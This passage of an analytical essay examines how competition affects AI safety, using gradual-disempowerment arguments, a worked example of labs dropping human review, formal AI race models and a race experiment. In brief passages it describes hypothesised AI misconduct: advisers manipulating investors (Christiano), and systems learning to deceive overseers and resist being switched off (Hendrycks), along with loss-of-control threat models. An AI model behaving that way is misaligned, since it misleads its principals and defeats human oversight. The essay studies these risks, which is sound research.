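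*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many actors, with no single defining event. Christiano similarly thinks there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence in a way that leads to extinction. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, and it depends on a long series of steps that nobody has been able to test together.

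### A worked case of dropping human review

Some invented numbers can show how the middle of the argument works. Suppose a laboratory uses AI to read scans for hospitals. Having a person review each reading costs $2 and catches one error in every 1,000 scans. An error costs the laboratory $1,000 in refunds and lost business, and costs patients $4,000 in delayed treatment. Per scan, the review is therefore worth

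to the laboratory: 1/1,000 × $1,000 = $1

to everyone: 1/1,000 × ($1,000 + $4,000) = $5

Everyone taken together gains $3 from the review, but the laboratory loses $1.

If the laboratory would make $3 profit per scan without the review, it makes $2 with the review and can carry on. If it would make only $0.50, it loses $0.50 on every scan it reviews and will eventually have to stop reviewing or close.

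The richer laboratory would still make more money by dropping the review, because four-fifths of the damage falls on patients whether or not the laboratory has rivals. Competition matters because it takes the choice away from managers who would have kept the review despite the lost profit.

This can happen through a price war. Suppose all the laboratories review their scans and earn $0.50 on each. One of them drops the review, saves $1, and cuts its price by $0.75. It earns $0.75 per scan, while any rival that matches the price and keeps reviewing loses $0.25. The rivals drop their reviews as well, and the price keeps falling until it is $1 below where it started. Every laboratory then earns $0.50 again, while hospitals pay $1 less per scan and patients suffer an extra $4 of harm on average.

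As with a developer deciding whether to delay a release, the outcome depends on the firm's share of the damage. The laboratory's share is 20%, and it would have to be above 40% for the review to pay. The result is quite sensitive to the other numbers as well:

| Change to the example | Cost of review to the laboratory | Worth to the laboratory | Worth to everyone | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
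| No change | $2.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 | Drops review |
| It pays half the damage | $2.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 | Keeps review |
| Reviewers catch three errors per 1,000 scans | $2.00 | $3.00 | $15.00 | Keeps review |
| People check only the tenth of scans that the AI finds hardest, and catch 0.8 errors per 1,000 | $0.20 | $0.80 | $4.00 | Keeps review |
| The AI improves, so reviewers catch one error per 5,000 scans | $2.00 | $0.20 | $1.00 | Drops review |
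| It pays half the damage, but slow readings also lose it $2 of business per scan | $4.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 | Drops review |

If courts make the laboratory pay half the damage, competition starts to favour review, because a laboratory that skips it has higher costs than its rivals. This works only if patients can prove that the laboratory made the error and if the laboratory can afford to pay them. Checking only the hardest scans doesn't depend on courts, and it is better for everyone than checking all of them, since it produces $4 of benefit for $0.20 instead of $5 for $2.

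When the AI improves, the laboratory rightly drops the review, which now costs $2 and prevents only $1 of harm. Many handovers of decisions to AI may be like this. If they are still worrying, the reason must be a loss that these figures leave out, such as people losing the ability to read scans or a say in how hospitals treat them. A court could hardly make the laboratory pay for its small contribution to such a loss.

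The final row is the only one in which rivals raise the cost of review. If all the laboratories reviewed their scans, none would lose business by being slow, and each would be $0.50 per scan better off than if none did. But any laboratory could gain $1.50 per scan if it alone dropped the review. It would save $2 in wages and take $2 of business from slower rivals, but pay $2.50 more in damages. These laboratories would have good reason to support a law requiring everyone to review, unlike those in the original example, which would lose money on the review even if their rivals did it too.

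### Customers and slow adoption

People often pay extra for safety, and makers of cars and baby products advertise it. A laboratory that used unreliable AI might likewise lose hospital customers to a more careful rival. In the example, a hospital that cared about its patients would pay an extra $1 for a reviewed scan to prevent $4 of harm to them, and competition would then push laboratories to keep their reviewers.

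But the hospital would have to know about the errors. If it buys 200 scans a month, dropping the review causes one more error about every five months, which it could easily blame on bad luck. Customers are good at punishing AI that fails often and obviously, but a firm probably wouldn't delegate much to such an AI in the first place. Rare errors are harder for customers to notice, unless someone collects and publishes the error rates of many suppliers.

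A broader objection is that AI will spread too slowly for any of this to happen soon. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications and their adoption happen at different speeds. They expect large economic and social effects to take decades. In the future they describe, people and organisations stay in control, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of people's jobs.

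Narayanan and Kapoor have some good examples of unreliable AI. Prospect, a British magazine, reports that they studied hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which often failed when used on real patients. Self-driving cars have also taken longer than expected because so many unusual situations come up on the road. Where Narayanan and Kapoor are right about reliability, the argument fails at its first step, because a hospital that keeps its doctors when the sepsis software doesn't work won't lose out to one that relies on the software.

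It is less clear whether the examples apply outside safety-critical fields. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI spreads slowly in those fields but says Narayanan and Kapoor understate its impact. A company can also let AI choose its suppliers, set its prices or place its advertisements without risking anyone's life, and usually without asking a regulator. Such decisions greatly influence an economy, so slow adoption in hospitals might not prevent much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

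The argument could still hold if adoption were slow, and Kulveit and colleagues explicitly don't rely on a sudden jump in what AI can do. If the process took forty years, courts would have more time to settle who pays for errors and governments more time to act, but people might also get used to each stage before the next one began. The argument does need AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption those scenarios share. If progress stopped while AI was still bad at some important kinds of work, people would keep those jobs and the bargaining power that comes with them.

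People may not be able to tell from early experience which of these futures is coming. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over some tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable. They then collapse shortly before automation is complete. While wages are rising, workers would see much the same thing as they would in a future where AI stopped improving.

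Narayanan may himself expect a lot of delegation. The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which he foresees that chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. If the post describes his view accurately, he and the people who worry about gradual disempowerment might agree that executives will follow the AI's advice. They would mostly disagree about whether the executives would still be in charge.

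### Whether a loyal AI can cost people control

People can delegate decisions and still control them. Clients of lawyers and fund managers, for example, stay in charge because they can ask questions, change their instructions or hire someone else. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, a company run by them should go on serving its owners.

This is a serious problem for Critch's story. The production web ends with companies using up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, and people unable to stop them. But the companies' owners need water too, and an AI loyal to them would presumably make sure they had it. Critch describes the companies' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters tuned for productive business practices, which sounds like AI that was never quite loyal.

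Christiano is more explicit, presenting his scenarios as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", the task of building AI that tries to do what its users want. In his first scenario, people train AI on goals that are easy to measure, such as raising profits or reducing reported crime, and the AI gets better at these while neglecting what people cared about. Investors still own shares in very profitable companies, but their AI advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is making a difference. Loyal advisers wouldn't do that, so this scenario can't show that competition is dangerous when AI is loyal.

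Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that society could drift from human interests even if each AI system does what its operator asks. For example, a company's board of directors might meet its AI chief executive every week. If rivals' AI executives act without waiting for meetings, the board might tell its own to do the same. The AI would warn that the company will drift from the board's wishes, and then obey. Over the next year, it would make thousands of choices that the board would have liked to discuss.

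This AI could be called loyal because it did as it was told, or disloyal because it took the company somewhere the board didn't want to go. I think it matters more whether the board had a better option. If every board would prefer that they all keep their weekly meetings, the boards are in the same position as the laboratories that lose business to faster rivals. A loyal AI could explain the problem to its board and even suggest terms for an agreement, but it couldn't make the other boards accept them. Competition law might also prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down together, in which case a government would have to impose the slowdown.

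An AI perfectly loyal to the laboratory in the example would advise it to drop its human reviewers. This would be good advice from the laboratory's point of view, but patients would be worse off. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about armies and police forces. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government has to be careful not to harm their families and neighbours. Replacing them with loyal machines would weaken this check on the government's power, and machines that always obeyed would remove it.

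Loyal AI would therefore prevent some of the worst outcomes, especially those in which companies end up serving nobody. It would do much less for people who have no AI acting for them, or whose influence comes from others needing their work.

### Taxes, ownership and the way back

Even if AI did nearly all the work, people could still own the AI, and a government could tax its earnings and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well under this arrangement. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get food, land or energy even though the economy as a whole is rich. Redistribution addresses absolute disempowerment fairly directly, at least while governments are willing to do it.

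They reply that redistribution would make people who used to depend on wages depend on the government instead, at the same time as the government stopped depending on their taxes. They compare this to rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income and can give their citizens less attention.

The comparison shows a risk, but not an inevitable outcome. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one. The order of events may matter a great deal. Citizens have much more bargaining power if they decide how to share the income from AI while they still do most of the work than if they wait until nobody needs their labor.

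It is also worth asking how fast owners who care about people would lose ground to owners who care only about growth. Suppose they all earn the same return, most of them reinvest everything, and one owner spends 5% of her returns on people. By the time the others' wealth has grown 10,000-fold, hers has grown by a factor of

10,000^0.95 ≈ 6,300

so she is still 63% as rich relative to them as she was at the start. If she spent half of her returns, her wealth would have grown only 100-fold, leaving her with 1% of her original relative position. Competition therefore erodes cheap values very slowly and expensive ones quickly. The laboratory with the thin margin has no such protection, because $1 per scan is more than its whole profit.

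This calculation assumes that the owner's property stays secure and that her AI hands over the money when she asks for it. It also offers little to people who own nothing. Kulveit and colleagues mention the argument that owning capital may not be enough to keep power during rapid growth, as when England's landed aristocracy lost influence to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution.

Another weak point is the jump from "costly to reverse" to "irreversible". Suppose the laboratory reads 500,000 scans a year and has dismissed its human reviewers. Hiring and training new ones would cost $1 million. If reviewing has a net benefit to society of $3 per scan, or $1.5 million a year, society would recover that cost in eight months. The laboratory would never recover it, because it would lose another $1 on every scan it reviewed. The decision is reversible, but someone else would have to pay for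 the reversal or make the laboratory carry it out.

A handover of decisions to AI is irreversible only if nobody is left who is both able and willing to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen because companies, governments and culture would weaken each other. A company that profits from automation would lobby against limits on it, and a government that depends on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters who want those limits. Kulveit and colleagues also expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because people gain more by evading a rule the more money it costs them, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may end up weaker than those that don't.

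This is probably the most speculative part of their case. A few large states have most of the world's economic and military power, and they could accept some losses to avoid a disaster that would also affect them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that in the past even terrible regimes depended on people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. They are right that full automation might remove this limit. But the automation would have to be nearly complete, since people could use any important job that still needed them to regain some influence.

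### How much depends on misaligned AI

Handing decisions to AI can cause harm even if the AI is aligned and every decision is fully reversible. If some of the harm from errors falls on outsiders, and customers can't see the errors, firms will review fewer decisions than would be best for everyone, and competition will make it hard for more careful firms to keep reviewing more. This would be an ordinary market failure, like pollution, and governments have remedies for it such as liability and mandatory checks.

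For a loss of influence to last, people also have to become dependent on AI across many parts of society at once, and the institutions that could reverse this have to weaken before anyone uses them. Misaligned AI isn't necessary, because a government or a small group of owners with loyal AI could also keep everyone else from regaining influence. In that case, "human disempowerment" would mean the disempowerment of most humans by a few.

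It seems that humanity as a whole would lose control only if AI at some point stopped doing what anyone wants, or if its owners were trapped in a competition that they all wanted to end but couldn't. Hendrycks describes the first possibility. He expects companies to set different limits on their AI systems, and he expects systems told not to get caught breaking the law to outperform those told never to break it. The most successful systems might then learn to deceive their overseers and make themselves hard to switch off. On this view, competition is one cause of misalignment, so the two are not really separate dangers. But much of his conclusion then depends on whether developers and users can detect such behaviour and refuse to buy systems that show it.

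The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, classifies these dangers separately. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, next to unreliable behaviour (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*), and threats to human autonomy under systemic risks, along with effects on jobs (heise online, *AI Safety Report 2026*). According to ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, experts disagree widely about loss of control, which some call implausible, and the report rates it as more likely if AI systems are misaligned. If control were lost, regaining it could be expensive or impossible.

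The assessment also supports parts of the argument that don't depend on AI being misaligned. Inside Privacy reports that AI agents act with more autonomy than earlier systems, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm, and that no combination of current methods eliminates failures completely. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Report Warns of Emerging Frontier Risks as Capabilities Accelerate* mentions evidence that heavy reliance on AI tools may weaken critical thinking. If that is true of people who review AI decisions, their reviews will catch fewer errors over time. In the laboratory example, this would make the review less useful to everyone and give the laboratory a better excuse to drop it, even though the AI hadn't improved.

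A developer can test its model for deception before release, but not for whether thousands of customers will stop checking the model's work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* accordingly treats much of managing gradual loss of control as happening after the developer's part, in how societies integrate AI and meet people's economic needs. Critch recommends both building AI that strongly prefers to keep people involved and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he says researchers still have to work out what level would be tolerable in any given industry.

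## What formal models of development races show

Researchers have built mathematical models of AI development races in which competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed. They solve most of these models for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. The models show what must be true for competition to reduce safety and how much difference an extra competitor makes, but they can't show that real developers behave this way.

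### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Capability mostly decides the race if *µ* is large, but a team can win by taking risks if *µ* is small. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

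A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a working AI. The enmity *e* runs from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the team gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

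*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Cutting safety wins a team just as much extra chance in both races, but it pays for the cut only when it would have won anyway, which is half the time with one rival and a fifth of the time with four.

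Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
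| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous than complete ignorance. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level *s* depends on *∆*, its lead over the second team. The second team could win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *∆*. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − *∆* to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). To make a challenge not worthwhile, the leader must keep its safety level at or below *∆*/*e*, so it can be more careful when its lead is larger.

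Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot (*µ* = 5, *e* = 0.5), the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

### Copying whatever pays

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which developers tend to imitate others who earn more and occasionally try another strategy at random. It doesn't assume that developers work out their best strategy.

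In one formal model, two developers at a time compete to complete *W* steps of development. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a cost *c* for its precautions. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and completes *v* steps per round, where *v* is more than 1. Each round brings a benefit *b*, which goes mostly to the faster developer. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and developers who finish together share it. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Each round, there is also a probability *q* that someone discovers its unsafe work, in which case nobody uses its product and it earns nothing for that round.

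Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

If *W* is small, the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two safe developers then earn *B*/(2*W*) each per round, and two unsafe ones earn *v* × (1 − *p*) × *B*/(2*W*), because they finish sooner but may suffer a disaster. Developers are therefore better off if they are all safe when

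*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. In a population split evenly between safe and unsafe developers, the safe ones do better only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

If skipping precautions makes development 50% faster, then at risks between 33% and 78%, unsafe developers spread even though everyone would earn more if they were all safe. In simulations with a risk of 75%, unsafe developers made up 81% of the population on average. At a risk of 90%, they almost disappeared.

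Conditional safety, in which a developer starts out safe and then copies its rival, doesn't help in a short race because the developer has already lost ground by the time it responds. It does help in a long race, where the benefits of each round outweigh the distant prize, even if unsafe work is hard to detect. Han and colleagues conclude that announcing that very powerful AI is imminent could itself make developers less careful.

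These models also give a reason to avoid over-regulation. When the risk of disaster is below 33%, developers earn more on average if they are all unsafe, because their extra speed makes up for the disasters. However, this counts only the developers' own payoffs, so if a disaster also hurt other people, safety could be the better choice at a much lower risk.

With more than two developers in each race, unsafe development spreads at even higher levels of risk, since it takes only one unsafe developer to beat all the safe ones.

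### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Safety lowers the chance of "doom", the paper's term for a catastrophe that affects every firm, but also delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

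A simplified version with invented formulas shows why. Suppose each of *n* firms spends *x* on speed and *y* on safety, out of a fixed budget. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the spending on speed, and the winner's AGI is safe with a probability proportional to *y*. If each firm wants to maximise its chance of winning with a safe AGI, then in equilibrium

*x*/(*x* + *y*) = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1)

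In a modeled race between two firms, each spends 33% of its budget on speed. With five firms, each spends 44%, because each has more to gain. A firm with one equal rival starts with a 50% chance of winning and can add at most 50 percentage points, while a firm with four equal rivals starts at 20% and can add up to 80.

The critical market size is the number of firms beyond which reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner. Suppose a safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner and doom costs every firm $100 billion. If the chance of doom is 30%, the winner gains $40 billion on average. If more competitors push the chance up to 60%, the winner loses $20 billion on average. But a firm that lets an equally careless rival win loses $60 billion on average, so it still prefers to race. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris summary (2026) that doom would affect firms whether or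 not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer in a market below the critical size, but more dangerous in a larger one. The likely reason is that the value of delay depends on market size. Below the critical size, AGI is worth having, and a poorly funded firm hurries because it faces a long wait. A richer firm will get there fairly soon anyway, so it gains less from extra speed and can put more into safety. Above the critical size, AGI is a loss on average, and going slowly at least postpones the loss. But if every firm has more resources, AGI will arrive soon whatever any one of them does, so going slowly delays it very little and each firm has less reason to hold back.

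Limits on computing power, which many people have proposed as a safety measure, could backfire in a market with only a few firms.

### When everyone shares the ruin

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that even the threat of a very large catastrophe might not frighten competitors into stopping.

Two players can deploy AGI, which is worth *V* if it works as intended and costs *I* to deploy. It works with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research. Otherwise, it causes a ruin that costs each player *D*. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other player, the follower, receives a share *S* of the value. Their payoffs are

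leader: (1 − *S*) × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

follower: *S* × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D*

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − *π*) × *D*, is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead as soon as

*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*) × *π*)

no matter how large *D* is. But deploying has a positive expected value for the leader only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*)/((1 − *S*) × *π*)

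For example, let *π* be 80%, *I* be $10 billion and *D* be $1,000 billion, and let the follower get nothing. Players deploy once AGI is worth $12.5 billion, but deployment isn't worthwhile until AGI is worth $262.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth $100 billion, the leader expects to lose $130 billion and the follower $200 billion, so each player would rather be the leader. If ruin were ten times as costly, players would still deploy at $12.5 billion, but deployment wouldn't be worthwhile below about $2,500 billion.

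The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if a player waits, a rival will deploy now at the same level of safety, so waiting never changes the risk. But a player that waits might give its rival a reason to wait as well, and by another of Tan's assumptions, *π* would then rise.

Suppose that if one player waits, there is a 50% chance that its rival also waits until *π* reaches 95%. Even if the player that waited first gets none of the prize, its expected loss is now

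0.5 × 5% × $1,000 billion + 0.5 × 20% × $1,000 billion = $125 billion

This is slightly better than the $130 billion it would lose by deploying. The break-even chance is about 47%, and it would be lower if ruin were more costly. So the size of the catastrophe deters players again once they can partly influence the risk.

Tan defends the assumption by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which each player expects its rival to go ahead. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

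A player's confidence in its own safety can intensify the race. If a player thinks its AGI would work with probability 80% and its rival's with only 75%, it has an extra reason to go first, worth 5% of *D*, the loss from a catastrophe. This reason grows stronger as the player's fear of a catastrophe increases. Both players can believe their own AGI is safer, though they can't both be right.

### What the results depend on

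The size of the catastrophe matters in Armstrong and colleagues' race but not in Tan's. Enmity measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster, so if a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, *e* is 0.1. At that value, with *µ* = 1 and no information, five teams would choose complete safety. The models differ because each team in Armstrong and colleagues' race chooses how safe its own AI will be, while Tan's players face the same risk whoever deploys and choose only who takes the prize. Real developers are probably in between, since they can do more testing but can't make a rival do the same.

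A race can reduce safety even when the harm from a disaster falls only on the developer that caused it. In Han and colleagues' model, unsafe developers still become more common under this condition, because a safe developer gets none of the prize when it competes against an unsafe one. If others share the harm, that externality is a second cause of reduced safety.

The economist Li Gan tries to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A faster lab has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He sets the strength of the contest so that three labs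 each spend half their computing power on improving their AI.

With those settings, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. For three labs, it would fall to 6% if a common rule set the pace, and to 12% if the labs chose separately but speed had no effect on who won the prize. The contest therefore seems to explain 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. But it explains only 39% if Gan first makes each lab count all the harm from its own research. The contest and the uncounted harm make each other worse, because a lab that counts only a third of the harm it causes will hurry for a third of the reward. These probabilities illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts.

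All these races also depend on the winner getting most of the prize. In Tan's model, an equal split removes any reason to go first. In the $1,000 billion example, the follower would need to get about 49% of the value before the players would wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly. That is a lot for a winner to give up, but real markets may already be less winner-take-all than Tan assumes. Customers can switch to an AI model released later, and several AI companies earn money at once.

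Finally, the models assume that safety slows a developer down and does little to help it win. This may often be wrong, because some customers prefer a well-tested model. Armstrong and colleagues' formula can be adapted to include them. Suppose each unit of safety still costs a team one unit of progress but wins back *k* units through customers' preference for it. The highest *c* − *s* + *k* × *s* then wins, and the equilibrium becomes

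*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n* × (1 − *k*))

If *µ* and *e* are 1 and *k* is 0.5, both teams in a two-team race choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster in a five-team race falls from 80% to 60%. If *k* is 1 or more, safety doesn't put a team at a disadvantage in the race, so every team chooses complete safety. Competition would then favour safety, as Amodei hopes. Han and colleagues include a similar effect, the chance that people find out about unsafe work and don't use the product, but it makes little difference in a short race because the final prize is worth much more than a round's sales.

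Requiring more safety work may also achieve less than it seems to. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs take computing power from customers and raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would have fallen further if the labs had kept capability research at the same pace.

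### Committing to go slower

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer approach. According to UChicago Harris, its rivals should respond by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. The commitment has to be credible, meaning that rivals have reason to believe the firm will keep it even when breaking it would benefit the firm.

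Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements between teams but don't model them. Their race can still show how a commitment would work. Suppose *µ* and *e* are 1, nobody knows anyone's capability, and one team binds itself to a safety level 0.2 higher than it would otherwise choose. The other teams then choose their best response:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Every team's safety without the commitment | 0.50 | 0.20 |
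| Safety of the committed team | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Safety its rivals then choose | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Chance of disaster, before and after | 50%, 34% | 80%, 76% |
| Committed team's payoff, before and after | 0.25, 0.30 | 0.040, 0.032 |

With two teams, the rival becomes more careful because it is now more likely to win, and so has more to lose from an unsafe AI. Both teams are better off. With five teams, the commitment hardly affects the others and costs the team that makes it. (A much smaller commitment could still pay slightly.)

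Even with two teams, the committed team has an incentive to break its promise. Once its rival has settled on a safety level of 0.62, the team could cut its own from 0.70 to about 0.57 and raise its payoff from 0.30 to 0.31. A rival that expects this won't respond to the promise.

Gan's model shows that restraint can also have the opposite effect. If one lab slows down a little, its rivals slow down only if

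*Π*/*B* > *N* × (*N* − 2)

where *Π* is the prize for winning, *B* is what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and *N* is the number of labs. Otherwise, they speed up. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs, the prize has to be worth more than three times what each lab keeps, and with five, more than 15 times. In a crowded race each lab starts with a small chance of winning, and when a rival falls back, the others may find that an extra effort is now worth making.

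Commitment also depends on how quickly competitors can see each other's actions. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance until they decide to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps earning money from its existing technology, though less if its rival gets further ahead. The risk of disaster ends only when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they never race beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop as well. Tan's cancellation doesn't apply here because stopping changes what the rival does.

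If each firm is slow to detect that the other has stopped, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. If detection is fast enough, they always stop eventually, and their average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay. But faster detection also reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. And if each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, both race until disaster, even if both would have been willing to stop.

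Some developers describe their position in much the same way. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve.

### What someone could observe

Some variables in these models have fairly close real-world counterparts. An outsider can count the leading developers and estimate how far each one is behind the leader. Developers know how much of their computing power goes to safety and how long a test takes, so an auditor could ask them. It should also be possible to estimate how long a developer would take to notice that a rival had paused.

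Nobody can directly observe the probability of a catastrophe, how much a developer would hate to lose, or how much an extra month's lead improves its chances. Gan infers the strength of the contest in his model from an assumed speed at which the labs race, so his results can't confirm that real labs race because of the contest. Experiments in which people play simplified races can at least test whether players respond to rivals as the models assume.

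The number of competitors is also a less reliable guide to risk than it looks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams can make the race safer, and the danger depends partly on the gap between the top two. In a version of Gan's model where each new lab adds its own risk, a lab may slow down as others join while the total risk still rises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' critical market size would be especially useful to know, but calculating it requires an estimate of the chance of doom, which is what people disagree about most.

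Users hardly appear in these models. In Gan's model, customers receive whatever computing power the labs don't use for research, but what they pay doesn't affect the labs' payoffs. In Han and colleagues' model, customers only stop using a product when someone discovers that it is unsafe. None of the models includes the decision to let an AI approve a loan or read a scan. Firms that delegate such decisions usually aren't racing for a single prize. The price war between laboratories that drop human review is closer to their situation, but a model of delegation would also need to include how people become dependent on AI and how hard it is for them to take decisions back. The race models leave out both.

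## What controlled experiments show

Only an experiment that varies competition can show that competition makes people less careful. The most direct experiment on AI races doesn't vary competition, and the experiments that vary it mostly measure honesty and generosity instead of safety.

### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) publicly registered two main hypotheses before collecting data for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and the results supported neither. People didn't play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict how they played. The findings behind the paper's title come from exploratory analyses prompted by these results, so they are better treated as hypotheses for the next experiment to test.

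Participants played online in pairs, each as a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time:

| Choice | Steps forward | Pay if the rival plays Safe | Pay if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

Players were paid in units worth 2 pence each. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had taken more steps won 100 units (£2), and tied players split the prize.

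The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the condition. In the 60% condition, a winner who had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

On average, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and the 90% conditions, and 64% of the time in the 10% condition, which Fernández Domingos and Han added later, after revising their model. The difference is significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that adjust for who took part. That adjustment matters because 69% of participants in the 10% condition were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition.

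The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who does the same earns 9 units plus half the prize, or 59. A single Unsafe choice would put the player half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even in the 90% condition, this carries a setback risk of only 1/9 × 90% = 10%, so the player can expect to earn

0.9 × (8 + 2.4 + 100) ≈ 99 units

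In the 60% condition, the same choice was worth about 103 units, so a player tempted to cheat just once had nearly the same incentive in both conditions.

### What predicted an unsafe choice

The exploratory analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, starting from the second round. It uses logistic regression, in which a coefficient *b* multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by *e*^*b*.

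The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In the simplest model that includes it, its coefficient is 0.863, so the odds of playing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the rival had played Unsafe. In a fuller model where the predictors can affect each other, the coefficient is 0.640 (*p* = 0.001), or 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) when the player's first choice is also included. With either of these coefficients, a 50% chance of playing Unsafe would rise to about 65%.

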